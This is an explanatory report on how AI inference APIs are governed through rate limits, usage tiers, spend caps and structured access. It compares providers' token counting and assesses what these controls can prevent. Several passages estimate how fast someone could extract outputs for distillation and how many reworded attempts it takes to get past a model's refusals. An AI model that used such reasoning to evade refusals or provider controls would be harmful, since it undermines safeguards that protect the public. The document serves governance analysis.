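# Rate limits, usage tiers and structured API access as governance of AI inference

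## What an inference API is and why access to it matters for governance

An inference API (application programming interface) lets one company's software use an AI model that runs on another company's servers. The customer's program sends text or images over the internet and receives the model's output. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission, but customers of an inference API never receive the weights. The provider, the company that serves the model and usually also developed it, keeps them on machines it controls and sets the terms on which others may use the model.

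Those terms have become fairly elaborate. Providers cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, sort customers into tiers by how much they have paid, check identities, give selected users early access to new models, read some of the prompts and outputs, and close accounts. They do this on their own authority and mostly for their own reasons. These controls nonetheless interest people who work on AI governance because they apply when someone uses a model, whereas most law on advanced AI applies much earlier.

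### The path of a request

Suppose an insurance firm has a program that uses a model to sort incoming complaints. The firm first opens an organization account, which is the billing account to which the provider's limits apply, and creates an API key, a string of characters that the program attaches to every request. The key is a "bearer" credential, meaning that the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, therefore warns customers in its *API Overview* to keep the key secret and out of any code that runs in a browser or an app. A valid key shows that the sender holds the firm's credential but does not identify the sender. If the firm discovers a leak, it can revoke the key, and the revocation takes effect within a few seconds. Most other changes to a key's permissions take effect within 15 minutes, though they occasionally take longer.

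When the request arrives, the provider's servers match the key to an organization and to a project, a subdivision the customer sets up inside its account, and count the usage against both. If the usage exceeds the customer's limits, the servers refuse the request; otherwise, they run the model.

The unit of counting is the token, a word or part of a word. OpenAI puts one token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, with the caveat that the same text can produce different counts depending on the model and the language. Each response comes back with a usage record. In the example that OpenAI gives in *Reviewing API usage and costs*, the customer's text came to 13 tokens and the model's reply to 7, for a total of 20. Input and output have different prices. Those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the entry for a model that reached customers in September 2026, are $10 per million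 input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates the small exchange would cost

(13 × $10 + 7 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00048,

or about two thousand such exchanges to the dollar.

However, customers can't reliably estimate the bill from the visible text, because recent models also generate "reasoning tokens", intermediate text that the customer does not see, before answering. OpenAI bills these as output and says a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. If the 13-token question set off 20,000 reasoning tokens, the charge would rise from a twentieth of a cent to about a dollar. Two requests that look alike from outside can therefore differ in price by a factor of 2,000, and by roughly as much in the computing work they require. A public rule about how much AI somebody uses would have to count hidden tokens as well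 as visible ones. Everyone else would have to rely on the provider's count of the hidden tokens, since even the customer receives only their number and not the text.

Every API response carries a unique request ID, which lets the customer and the provider trace the exchange later. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain the prompt, the response and the results of classifiers, programs that flag text likely to break the rules. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI will leave approved customers' content out of the logs, and those customers then become responsible for making sure that their own users follow the rules. It still counts their tokens for billing. A provider therefore has a nearly complete record of how much customers use its API, but an incomplete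 record of the content, because it has agreed to leave some of it out.

### What training thresholds leave out

Existing rules for advanced AI mostly apply to training, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Evaluations or a European Commission decision can also bring a model under these duties. Caputo expects the threshold to play a larger role than the word "presumption" suggests, because the rest of the definition is vague. The United States had a similar reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the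 executive order behind it in January 2025.

Capability also grows with the compute spent at inference, which these thresholds do not count. A developer can have a model work through a problem at length before answering, or generate many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference at inference. The second model would fall a factor of ten below the EU threshold, while the first would be a factor of ten above it. Ansari did not measure the effect, so its size is uncertain, though its direction is less so. OpenAI sells the extra compute as a setting, with up to seven levels of "reasoning effort" from none to max, and claims that higher levels give better answers. Even if a threshold measured capability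 perfectly, a regulator could use it only to identify models that deserve attention, not to learn who is running them, how intensively, or for what purpose.

### Who, how much, which capabilities, and who is watching

Access rules apply at that later point. They determine four separate things: who may use a model, how much they may use it, which capabilities they get, and who can observe what they do with it.

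OpenAI distinguishes between how much a customer can use its models and which models the customer can use. An organization that buys more credit moves up to a higher usage tier, which has higher rate limits (caps on requests or tokens per unit of time). But OpenAI says that reaching a tier does not give a customer access to every model. A security researcher with a small quota for ordinary models could have access to one that finds security holes in software, while a retailer with a very large quota might not.

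OpenAI sets its API rate limits for organizations and projects rather than individual users, so when a firm with a million users builds its product on the API, the limits apply to the firm. OpenAI suggests that customers limit their own users and consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who goes over, but whether they do so is largely up to them. Where OpenAI has agreed to keep a customer's content out of its logs, the customer also has to do much of the monitoring.

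The four also differ in what they can prevent. A cap on volume can slow a harm that takes millions of outputs, such as mass-produced fraud, but it does little against a harm that takes one good answer, such as the missing step in making a toxin. Withholding a capability works against harms that take one answer, but it also turns away people with good reasons to ask, which is part of the case for vetting some users and releasing a capability to them first. An identity check does little by itself against either kind of harm. It may deter misuse, and it makes it possible to hold someone responsible afterwards if someone kept a record of what the account did.

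### Structured access

Toby Shevlane named the general idea in *Structured access* (2022). He proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of openly publishing it. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while still letting people use the safe ones. To do this, the developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get round the restrictions.

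*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter account by Shevlane, uses OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as its example. OpenAI let researchers and approved companies send inputs to GPT-3 and receive its outputs, but kept the model itself. It prohibited certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could enforce these rules by monitoring customers' use and cutting off those who broke them. A developer that publishes a model's weights generally cannot know what people do with their copies, and it cannot take the copies back.

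An API gives a provider limits that it can change after launch, logs that show what people are doing, and the power to revoke access for one customer or all. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A provider that finds its model is causing serious harm can restrict the model's uses or withdraw it. This seems to be the strongest of his arguments because nobody has to predict the harms in advance, though the provider must notice them and act on them even if doing so reduces its sales.

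Withdrawal is also limited, because it stops future use but does not affect the outputs that customers already hold. Those outputs can be valuable because of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A customer who collects enough answers from a strong model can pass some of its ability on to their own model, and the original provider cannot limit, log or revoke the use of that second model. The leak that Shevlane's second job is meant to stop therefore need not involve a break-in, since a large number of ordinary paid requests may be enough. This gives caps on volume a possible security use, largely separate from keeping servers running.

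Unless an outside body sets the rules, structured access also leaves a private company to decide what the public may do with a powerful technology, and those who disagree have no obvious place to appeal. OpenAI, for example, decided by itself which applications of GPT-3 to permit. Shevlane suggested that a developer could hand such decisions to a trusted and neutral third party, and that governments might eventually prohibit certain applications.

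### Private controls and public purposes

Providers built most of their present controls to manage capacity, fraud and revenue. OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: protecting against abuse, giving everyone fair access, and managing the load on its infrastructure. Its example of abuse is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests in order to overload it. A customer who asks for help with a weapon, slowly and well under the limit, would not trigger such a control. Organizations move up the usage tiers by buying credit, and a payment record shows that a customer can pay but gives little evidence of what the customer intends.

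A lack of technology does not seem to be the main obstacle to using these controls for a public purpose. Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis in production. These included token accounting for each request, account identity and rate limits, which all four companies had. The count is largely one person's, though a second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Ansari does not claim that the mechanisms are good enough for a regulator to rely on. The fifteen count as ready only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself.

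It is less clear how well API controls work on customers of commercial providers. Each control has to be assessed separately, based on whether it still works on people with a reason to evade it and whether the provider would keep enforcing it when that means losing a paying customer.

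## How rate limits work

Each time a request arrives, the provider's servers check whether the account is still within its rate limits. Anthropic does this for the Claude models with the token bucket algorithm, according to its *Rate limits* documentation. Network engineers also use this algorithm to hold internet traffic to an agreed rate.

### The token bucket

The "tokens" in this algorithm are permits, not pieces of text. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B permits and refills at r permits per second until full. When a request needs c permits and the bucket holds at least that many, the server removes c permits and passes the request on. Otherwise, the server refuses the request and leaves the bucket unchanged. A provider can require one permit per request or one per text token, depending on what it wants to limit.

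If the bucket held b permits at the last check, then t seconds later it holds min(B, b + rt). Over any period of T seconds, the requests that get through can cost at most

B + rT

permits in total. This is because every permit spent was either in the bucket at the start, where there were at most B, or flowed in during the period, when at most rT did. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, gives a more formal proof. The refill rate therefore sets the long-run average, and the capacity sets the largest burst.

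Suppose the limit is 60 requests a minute, so r is 1 per second, and the bucket is full with a capacity of 10. If a program sends 15 requests at once, the server admits 10 and refuses 5. Three seconds later the bucket holds 3 permits, so three of the refused requests can get through on a second try, and the other two have to wait two more seconds. The program can make at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests in the first minute. With a capacity of 60, the maximum would be 120, twice the nominal limit, and with a capacity of 1 it would be 61.

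A provider that wants "60 a minute" to mean roughly 60 in any minute therefore has to keep the bucket small, which makes the limit about one request a second. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce the limit this way. A program that sends five requests at once and nothing else that minute could have four refused, even though it used only a twelfth of its allowance. Anthropic also says that capacity refills "up to your maximum limit", which sounds more like a bucket of 60, so customers can't tell from the documentation how large a burst they can send.

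Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gets a similar result by counting requests over windows of 1 or 10 seconds. A limit of 600 requests a minute can then mean 10 in any one second. Microsoft also keeps a running count of text tokens, which it resets every minute. In principle, a customer could use a full allowance just before a reset and another just after it, which isn't possible with a bucket because it refills continuously.

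### What counts against a limit

Providers apply several limits at once and stop a customer who reaches any one of them. OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, and also limits images and minutes of audio for some models. An account limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute could reach its request limit with 20 short questions while using few of its tokens. Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, and for some of them it limits tokens but not requests, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

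The companies also disagree about what a token is worth. One difference concerns prompt caching. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the conversation so far, and the provider can save the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. OpenAI counts cached input in full against its tokens-per-minute limits. Anthropic leaves input that it reads from the cache out of its input limit. If a share h of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of L passes L / (1 − h) tokens in total, so with a limit of 2 million and a cache share of 80%, the customer can send

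2,000,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 10,000,000

input tokens a minute. OpenAI describes one deployment, an agent that works through long tasks with many tool calls, in which the cache share was above 90%. Under Anthropic's rule, that customer's effective limit would be at least ten times the stated one. At the time of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had yet another rule for its Priority Tier, which gave customers reserved capacity: a token read from the cache counted as a tenth of a token.

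Output is harder to count because the provider doesn't know the length of an answer when the request arrives. The customer can set a maximum, which is often much longer than the eventual answer. OpenAI counts either this maximum or its estimate of the tokens in the request, whichever is greater, toward the rate limit. Microsoft counts the sum of the two. Anthropic counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so its customers lose nothing by setting a high maximum. AWS's main service initially deducts the input plus the maximum from the customer's quota and corrects the figure when the answer is complete. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output token uses up 5, 10 or 15 tokens of the quota for some models.

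Suppose a customer sends 1,000 tokens of input, none of it cached, allows up to 4,000 tokens of output and receives 200.

| Provider | What it counts | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The greater of the maximum output and the estimated request | 4,000 |
| Microsoft | The estimated request plus the maximum output | 5,000 |
| Anthropic | Actual input and actual output, against separate limits | 1,000 and 200 |
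| AWS, for Claude Opus 5.5 | Actual input plus ten times actual output | 3,000, after an initial 5,000 |

The same exchange uses between 1,200 and 5,000 tokens of allowance, depending on where the customer sends it. A regulator that wanted to set a threshold in tokens per minute would therefore have to define its own unit and have each company convert its counts to that unit.

It would also have to decide whether to add up usage across models. OpenAI gives some families of models a shared limit. Anthropic does the same for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, but gives most of its newer models separate limits. In the lowest of Anthropic's three standard sets of limits, eight models or groups of models have a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute each, and two have a limit of 500,000 each. A customer using them all at once could send 17 million uncached input tokens a minute, which is 8.5 times the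 limit for Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

Batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, have their own limits. Anthropic caps the number of requests waiting in the queue, at 200,000 in its lowest standard set of limits and 500,000 in its highest, while OpenAI caps the number of input tokens waiting for each model. Customers can add more requests as the queue clears, so their total use depends on how fast the provider processes them. Neither cap counts output, which is what someone would want for distillation. Because such a customer can usually wait for the answers, batch limits are at least as relevant to extraction as the better-known per-minute limits.

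### Refusals and retries

When a request exceeds a limit, the server refuses it and returns the code 429, the web's standard signal for "too many requests". The response often includes the number of seconds to wait. Customers' programs usually handle this automatically with exponential backoff, which means waiting briefly, trying again, and lengthening the wait after each failure. They add a small random delay so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* says the company's software library retries twice by default. At OpenAI and Microsoft, failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending without a pause can stay blocked for longer.

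A 429 does not always mean that the customer used too much. OpenAI and Anthropic return different codes, 503 and 529 respectively, when their own servers are overloaded, but Microsoft may return a 429 for either overuse or overload. Anthropic also returns a 429 when an account reaches its monthly spend cap, and retrying then fails until access resumes. On one of AWS's services, an account can run out of output allowance mid-answer. The model then stops generating and the customer receives the unfinished text, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*.

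These signals exist to help customers stay within their limits. Successful responses can also report how many requests and tokens remain and when the allowance will be full again. This information is equally useful to honest developers and to someone who wants to copy a model's outputs as fast as the account allows. Such a user can stay just below the limit for weeks without an error. A rate-limit error is also weak evidence of misuse, since a badly written program or a successful product launch can cause one too.

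### Ramp limits

An account can also receive a 429 while well below its rate limits, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached 1 million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 10 million takes six increases, or about 90 minutes, even if the customer's rate limit already permits the higher level. OpenAI says the exact point at which it intervenes varies by model and traffic conditions.

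Anthropic sets its ramp limit at the account's highest recent per-minute usage of a model plus a fixed step. A customer can therefore raise its peak usage by one step each minute until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. With a hypothetical step of 300,000 tokens, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per minute would take 30 minutes. The ramp limit falls after a period of lower usage, but never below a starting amount. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately and again leaves out tokens read from the cache.

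Unlike ordinary rate limits, ramp limits depend on an account's recent usage. They would slow a thief who stole the API key of a little-used account and tried to use the account's whole allowance at once. But the delay is probably an hour or two at most, and Anthropic does not apply ramp limits to batch jobs. The limits seem mainly meant to give the provider time to move hardware to where the demand is.

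### Load and fair access

Anthropic limits usage for much the same reasons as OpenAI (to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage load), and also to protect customers from spending more than they meant to.

Experimental evidence supports the claim that one heavy customer can slow down others. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) had two clients share a system running SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. One client sent requests at a fixed, modest rate, while the other sent more requests and asked for longer answers. With plain SGLang, the modest client waited roughly three and a half minutes for the first token of an answer, 66 times as long as the 3.2 seconds it waited with a scheduler the researchers had designed. The researchers set up the test to provoke interference, so it does not show how often customers of a commercial provider experience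 similar delays.

Their results also suggest that giving customers fair total throughput is not enough. Two existing schedulers that even out throughput over time still left the modest client waiting 28 and 32 times as long. A per-minute cap has a similar weakness, because a customer can stay within it and still send everything in one burst. Providers therefore have good reason to enforce their limits over seconds and to add ramp limits.

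Fixed rate limits keep any one customer from taking over a provider's servers, but the provider needs other measures when many customers are busy at the same time. If N customers each have a bucket with capacity B and refill rate r, together they can use up to N(B + rT) in T seconds. To guarantee all of this, a provider would need enough hardware for every customer's maximum at once, and most of it would usually stand idle. Anthropic accordingly describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums. Microsoft lowers some customers' effective limits when its shared capacity runs short, typically for a few hours.

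Rate limits also waste capacity when few customers are busy, because a customer who has reached the limit has to wait even if the servers are idle. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) makes this criticism, and the survey *Taming the Titans* (2025) repeats it. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) proposes throttling users only when the memory that holds the intermediate results of their requests is overloaded. This makes sense for getting the most out of expensive hardware, but it would be a bad way to slow down extraction, since a patient customer could collect unlimited outputs at quiet times. A limit meant for security has to hold even when nobody else needs the capacity, and a provider that only cares about load has a commercial reason to relax it then.

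### Where tokens and compute diverge

People who want to govern AI by the compute it uses could probably estimate that compute tolerably well from token counts for a single model with a stable pattern of use, but the estimates are poor across models and customers.

Model size is the most obvious reason for limits to differ between models, since a larger model generally does more arithmetic for each token. But Anthropic gives the small Claude Haiku 5.5 the same token limits as the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 gets a quarter of their token allowance in the lowest standard set of limits, so Anthropic does seem to take cost or scarcity into account for some models.

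Input and output also place different demands on the hardware. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, and the main limit is how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It produces an answer one token at a time and must read the saved results for all the earlier tokens each time, so the main limit is usually memory. AWS counts output tokens more heavily than input tokens toward its rate limits, which reflects some difference of this sort, but its multipliers don't measure compute. They are 5 for Claude models up to version 4.7, 15 for version 4.8 and 10 for several later ones, and the work per token is unlikely to have risen and fallen in that way.

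Caching removes some of the work of processing input. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports a test in which a series of prompts was run 2,300 times. With caching, the first token arrived 7% sooner for prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 67% sooner for those above 150,000. OpenAI therefore overstates the work when it counts cached tokens toward its rate limits like any others. Anthropic doesn't count them, which understates the work, because the saved results still take up memory and the model still has to read them for every token of the answer.

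Serving systems also batch requests from different customers, a process separate from batch jobs. They run these requests through the model together, so that many requests share the cost of each pass. A token produced on a busy server can therefore cost less than the same token on a quiet one. This difference does not appear in any customer's usage record, and dividing the cost of a shared pass between customers requires a convention for allocating it.

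Hidden reasoning can make rate limits a poor measure of compute. Customers can't turn reasoning off on several of Anthropic's newest models, though they can have it left out of the response. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model generates them, presumably including reasoning tokens. OpenAI's published formula uses only the customer's stated maximum and the length of the request. If the formula is taken literally, a short question that set no maximum and led to 20,000 reasoning tokens would use very little of the allowance but a lot of compute. The bill would still reflect those tokens, so billing records are probably a better basis for estimating compute than rate-limit counters.

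### Volume and harmful answers

Rate limits are useful against a flood of requests. However many a malicious program sends, the account can't use more than B + rT, and the server can refuse the rest without running the model.

Rate limits slow bulk extraction much less than one might expect. Suppose somebody wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Claude Opus 5.5 to train their own model. The lowest standard limit is 400,000 output tokens a minute, so generating a billion tokens would take 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. Several accounts would shorten the time, though the spend cap might well stop the extraction before it finishes. The limit is this high because Anthropic set it to suit ordinary businesses, which use a lot of tokens.

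A rate limit doesn't prevent a single harmful answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens uses only 0.25% of that customer's output allowance for one minute. The bucket algorithm compares the number of permits a request requires with the number available, and a request for help with a nerve agent can require exactly as many as a request for help with a cake. Lowering the limit doesn't change this unless the new limit is too low for the account to get one full answer.

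Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person may be able to get round a refusal by trying many different wordings. Rate limits help a little here because they slow those attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and that the attempts are independent, so that the person needs 10,000 on average. This would take two and a half minutes at 4,000 requests a minute; nearly three hours at 60 a minute; and 500 days at 20 a day. The lowest limit is a real obstacle, but almost no business could run a product on 20 requests a day. A provider could reserve such a low limit for accounts it already suspects, but to find those accounts it would have to examine their requests.

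## How usage tiers and spending caps set a customer's budget

A rate limit controls how fast an account can use a model, but not how much it can use over a month. Providers usually control monthly use with a spend cap, the most an organization account may spend in a month before access stops. Both limits depend on the account's usage tier. New customers start in a low tier and move up as they pay more, use more, or remain customers longer.

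### How accounts move up

Until October 2026, OpenAI had a free tier and five paid ones. An organization entered Tier 1 by paying $5 and reached Tier 5 once it had paid $1,000 in total. On October 6, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company replaced the five paid tiers with three, called Build, Launch and Grow. OpenAI moves organizations up automatically when their total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. The change raised some customers' monthly limits without lowering anyone's.

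| Total paid to OpenAI | Monthly limit before October 6, 2026 | Monthly limit since |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 (Tier 1) | $500 (Build) |
| $50 | $500 (Tier 2) | $500 (Build) |
| $100 | $1,000 (Tier 3) | $5,000 (Launch) |
| $250 | $5,000 (Tier 4) | $5,000 (Launch) |
| $500 | $5,000 (Tier 4) | $200,000 (Grow) |
| $1,000 | $200,000 (Tier 5) | $200,000 (Grow) |

OpenAI used to require some customers to wait as well as pay before they could move up a usage tier. An answer in a thread on its developer forum, *Using limit / monthy limit*, describes one tier that required more than $50 in payments and more than seven days since the first payment. OpenAI removed the waiting periods from its published table before it dropped the five tiers.

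In autumn 2025, Anthropic had four similar tiers, which customers reached by buying $5, $40, $200 or $400 of credit. The top tier allowed $5,000 of usage a month. The company now places organizations according to "usage history and account standing". Some new customers begin in an Evaluation tier, whose limits Anthropic does not publish. The standard tiers are Start, Build and Scale, with monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. A fifth tier, Custom, has no monthly cap. Buying credit no longer moves a customer up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but customers can ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. The switch may have come after June 2, 2026, since the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* do not mention it up to that date.

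Google still bases its usage tiers on both payments and time. A customer of its Gemini API enters Tier 1 by linking a billing account and can then spend $250 a month. Tier 2 requires $100 in payments and three days since the first successful payment, and its monthly cap is $2,000. Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days, and Google lists its cap as $20,000 to "$100,000+". Spending on any Google Cloud service counts toward these thresholds, so a longtime Google Cloud customer can qualify for the highest tier before using the Gemini API. In 2025, Google required more than $250 and 30 days for Tier 2, and customers had to request the upgrade. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced the lower thresholds, automatic upgrades and monthly caps on March 16, 2026.

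All three companies have therefore made it easier to get a large allowance, and rate limits have also risen without customers having to become more trustworthy. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for its $5 customers from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). It now gives Build customers 1 million a minute on its larger models. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 match those that only its top tier had for Opus models a year earlier. New hardware seems to explain some of this. When Anthropic raised its Opus limits in May 2026, it cited a deal for the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (The Next Web, *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits*).

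### What a payment record can screen for

A thief with a stolen card can buy credit and use it within minutes. OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing* explains that if the card's owner disputes the payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit from the account. This recovers nothing once the thief has used the credit. A low cap on new accounts limits the loss, and a waiting period gives the owner time to notice. Google's 30 days is probably long enough for a monthly card statement to arrive, whereas only the most attentive owners would notice within three days.

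Tiers also make throwaway accounts less useful, because somebody who loses one account has to start again in the lowest tier with another. However, the $500 that a customer pays to reach OpenAI's Grow tier buys $500 of usage, so anyone who meant to use that much anyway pays nothing extra for the promotion and can then spend up to 400 times as much in a single month. Waiting periods are harder to get around with money, though a patient person can open accounts early and let them age.

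A good payment record is weak evidence of good intent, because a company that wants to copy a rival's model also has reason to pay on time. The record shows only that somebody controlled a working means of payment, so establishing identity takes a separate check. It doesn't show competence either, since a start-up can pay promptly for a year and still build a product that lets its users do whatever they like with the model. And because the tier belongs to the account, a thief who steals an established customer's API key also gets that customer's allowance.

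Providers seem to look at more than payments. Google warns that it may, in rare cases, refuse an upgrade because of "other factors identified during the review process", and in 2025 it attributed the extra checks to an automated abuse protection system. Anthropic says its low starting limits help prevent fraud and abuse, but it does not define "account standing", which might include past breaches of its rules. Undisclosed criteria are harder to game than a price list, but they are also harder for honest customers to meet or dispute.

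### What a month's budget buys

Suppose a customer uses only Claude Opus 5.5, at a list price of $20 per million output tokens, and ignore the cost of input. Start's $500 cap then buys

$500 / $20 × 1,000,000 = 25 million output tokens.

The order of Anthropic's standard sets of rate limits suggests that the lowest set applies to Start. If so, a Start customer can generate 400,000 output tokens a minute and would reach the spending cap in 62.5 minutes at that rate. Access then stops until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher cap. Spread over 30 days, the same budget allows about 580 tokens a minute, or 0.14% of the rate limit. Scale's $200,000 cap buys 10 billion tokens, which would last about three and a half days at 2 million a minute.

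The table repeats the calculation for each tier and adds OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens. It leaves out ramp limits, which would lengthen the shorter times. The OpenAI figures are also calculated for short prompts, with the maximum output set to the actual length of the answer.

| Tier and model | Monthly cap | Output tokens the cap buys | Time to use them at the full rate |
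|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start, Opus 5.5 | $500 | 25 million | 62.5 minutes |
| Anthropic Build, Opus 5.5 | $1,000 | 50 million | 50 minutes |
| Anthropic Scale, Opus 5.5 | $200,000 | 10 billion | 83 hours |
| OpenAI Build, Astra | $500 | 10 million | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI Launch, Astra | $5,000 | 100 million | 25 minutes |
| OpenAI Grow, Astra | $200,000 | 4 billion | 100 minutes |

In every row, a customer running at full speed reaches the spend cap long before the month ends. The cap therefore limits total volume, while the rate limit mostly determines how much usage the customer can concentrate in a short period. Real customers would get fewer output tokens than the table shows, since input costs money too. However, a monthly cap is weaker around the end of the month, because a Scale customer could use one allowance in the last 83 hours of a month and another in the first 83 hours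 of the next, for 20 billion tokens in a week.

A spending cap can slow bulk extraction far more than a rate limit does. At the lowest standard rate limit, a customer could collect a million answers in about 42 hours. Those answers would cost $20,000, which is 40 months of budget on Start but only a tenth of one month's budget on Scale. Someone who wants to train a model on Claude's answers therefore has to reach Scale, negotiate a higher limit, or use many accounts.

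A cap in dollars also avoids some of the problems of counting tokens, because prices usually weigh output more heavily than input and large models more heavily than small ones. But prices change for commercial reasons. When OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on July 30, 2026, every customer could buy five times as many Luna tokens under the same cap. A regulator that set a threshold in dollars would have to revise it often or accept that it would loosen as AI gets cheaper.

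Caps also don't always stop spending exactly at the limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes the limit OpenAI assigns from any lower limit customers set themselves, and says that spending can run slightly past the customer's own limit before requests stop. Google's equivalent has a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any usage in that time. Those charges can be large when something goes wrong. One developer reported charges growing by $200 in 20 minutes even after deleting every API key, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*.

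Google has since added a limit on how fast customers can spend, which Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) dates to June 23. Where it applies, a Tier 1 customer can spend at most $10 in any ten minutes, so using up the $250 monthly cap takes over four hours. Tier 3 customers can spend $200 in ten minutes. For Tier 2, Google has listed both $50 and $200. The limit protects better against a stolen key than a monthly cap alone, because it gives the owner some time to notice.

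### The budget in FLOP

A spend cap can also be converted, roughly, into the unit that training thresholds use. A common approximation is that a model performs 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights that take part in producing a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude Opus 5.5, so take Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, as a stand-in. Scale's 10 billion tokens would then require

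2 × 49 billion × 10 billion ≈ 10²¹ FLOP,

or a ten-thousandth of the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would take about 10,000 such accounts, spending some $2 billion between them in a month, to use as much compute as the threshold.

The estimate is probably low. Opus 5.5 may be larger than the stand-in, and the calculation leaves out both the work of processing the input and the extra arithmetic of relating each token to a long text before it. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, the account would use only 1% of the threshold in a month.

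Such an account is still large enough to matter, because a person can do a lot with an existing model using far less compute than it took to train. Ten billion tokens is ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A usage threshold would have to be based on the harm that a given number of answers can do, and would probably be several orders of magnitude below the training thresholds.

### Who loses when money sets the limits

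Rationing by payment requires no staff and no questions about the customer's plans, and anyone can read the price list. It also tends to give capacity to people who value it enough to pay. But it disadvantages people whose work is worth more than their budget, such as students and small charities, and people in countries where $100 is a large sum or foreign card payments are difficult.

Developers have complained about this for years. One, in the forum thread *Forced to switch to Amazon Bedrock for images*, called it the "gentrification of AI" and predicted that only large corporations would be able to provide widely used apps. Another, in *Can we get some clarification on tiers and latency?*, objected that smaller customers pay the same price per call and get less for it. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, and they are weaker now that entry-level limits have risen. A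 hobbyist is unlikely to need more than 1 million tokens a minute, though a small company might if its product suddenly becomes popular.

Problems also arise when the provider's records don't match what the customer has done. In *Still stuck in Free tier after adding credits*, a member of an organization with grants from OpenAI reported that it had used more than $50 but was still in the free tier, and that most of its GPT-5 requests failed. OpenAI now counts credit purchases toward a higher tier, so usage paid for by a grant would presumably still not count. Anthropic handles one similar case better. If an organization links a Team subscription to receive monthly API credits, Anthropic moves it to at least the Build tier so that the full $500 credit fits under its cap.

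In April 2026, Google's caps blocked image generation for the live service of the developer who posted *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*. The developer had spent $226.97 that month and met the published conditions for Tier 2. Google's billing page showed the higher tier, but its servers still enforced the lower one, a problem that a large customer could have taken to an account manager.

Another objection to rationing by payment concerns security. The organizations best able to extract a model's abilities in bulk have plenty of money, and tiers based on payment give them the largest allowances. The tightest limits fall on people with little money, who aren't obviously more dangerous.

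### Negotiated limits

The largest customers can get limits outside the published tiers. Anthropic arranges limits for Custom customers through their account teams. OpenAI tells customers who need higher limits to contact support, and Google has a request form but promises only to do its best.

According to a post in *API Platform*, OpenAI's customers used to message each other privately to work out what other tiers allowed, until OpenAI let them view every tier's limits. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their standard limits, but neither lists the limits it has negotiated with some customers, how many customers have them, or the conditions attached. The heaviest users are the most likely to need negotiated limits, so the published tables may describe most accounts but miss a large share of the usage.

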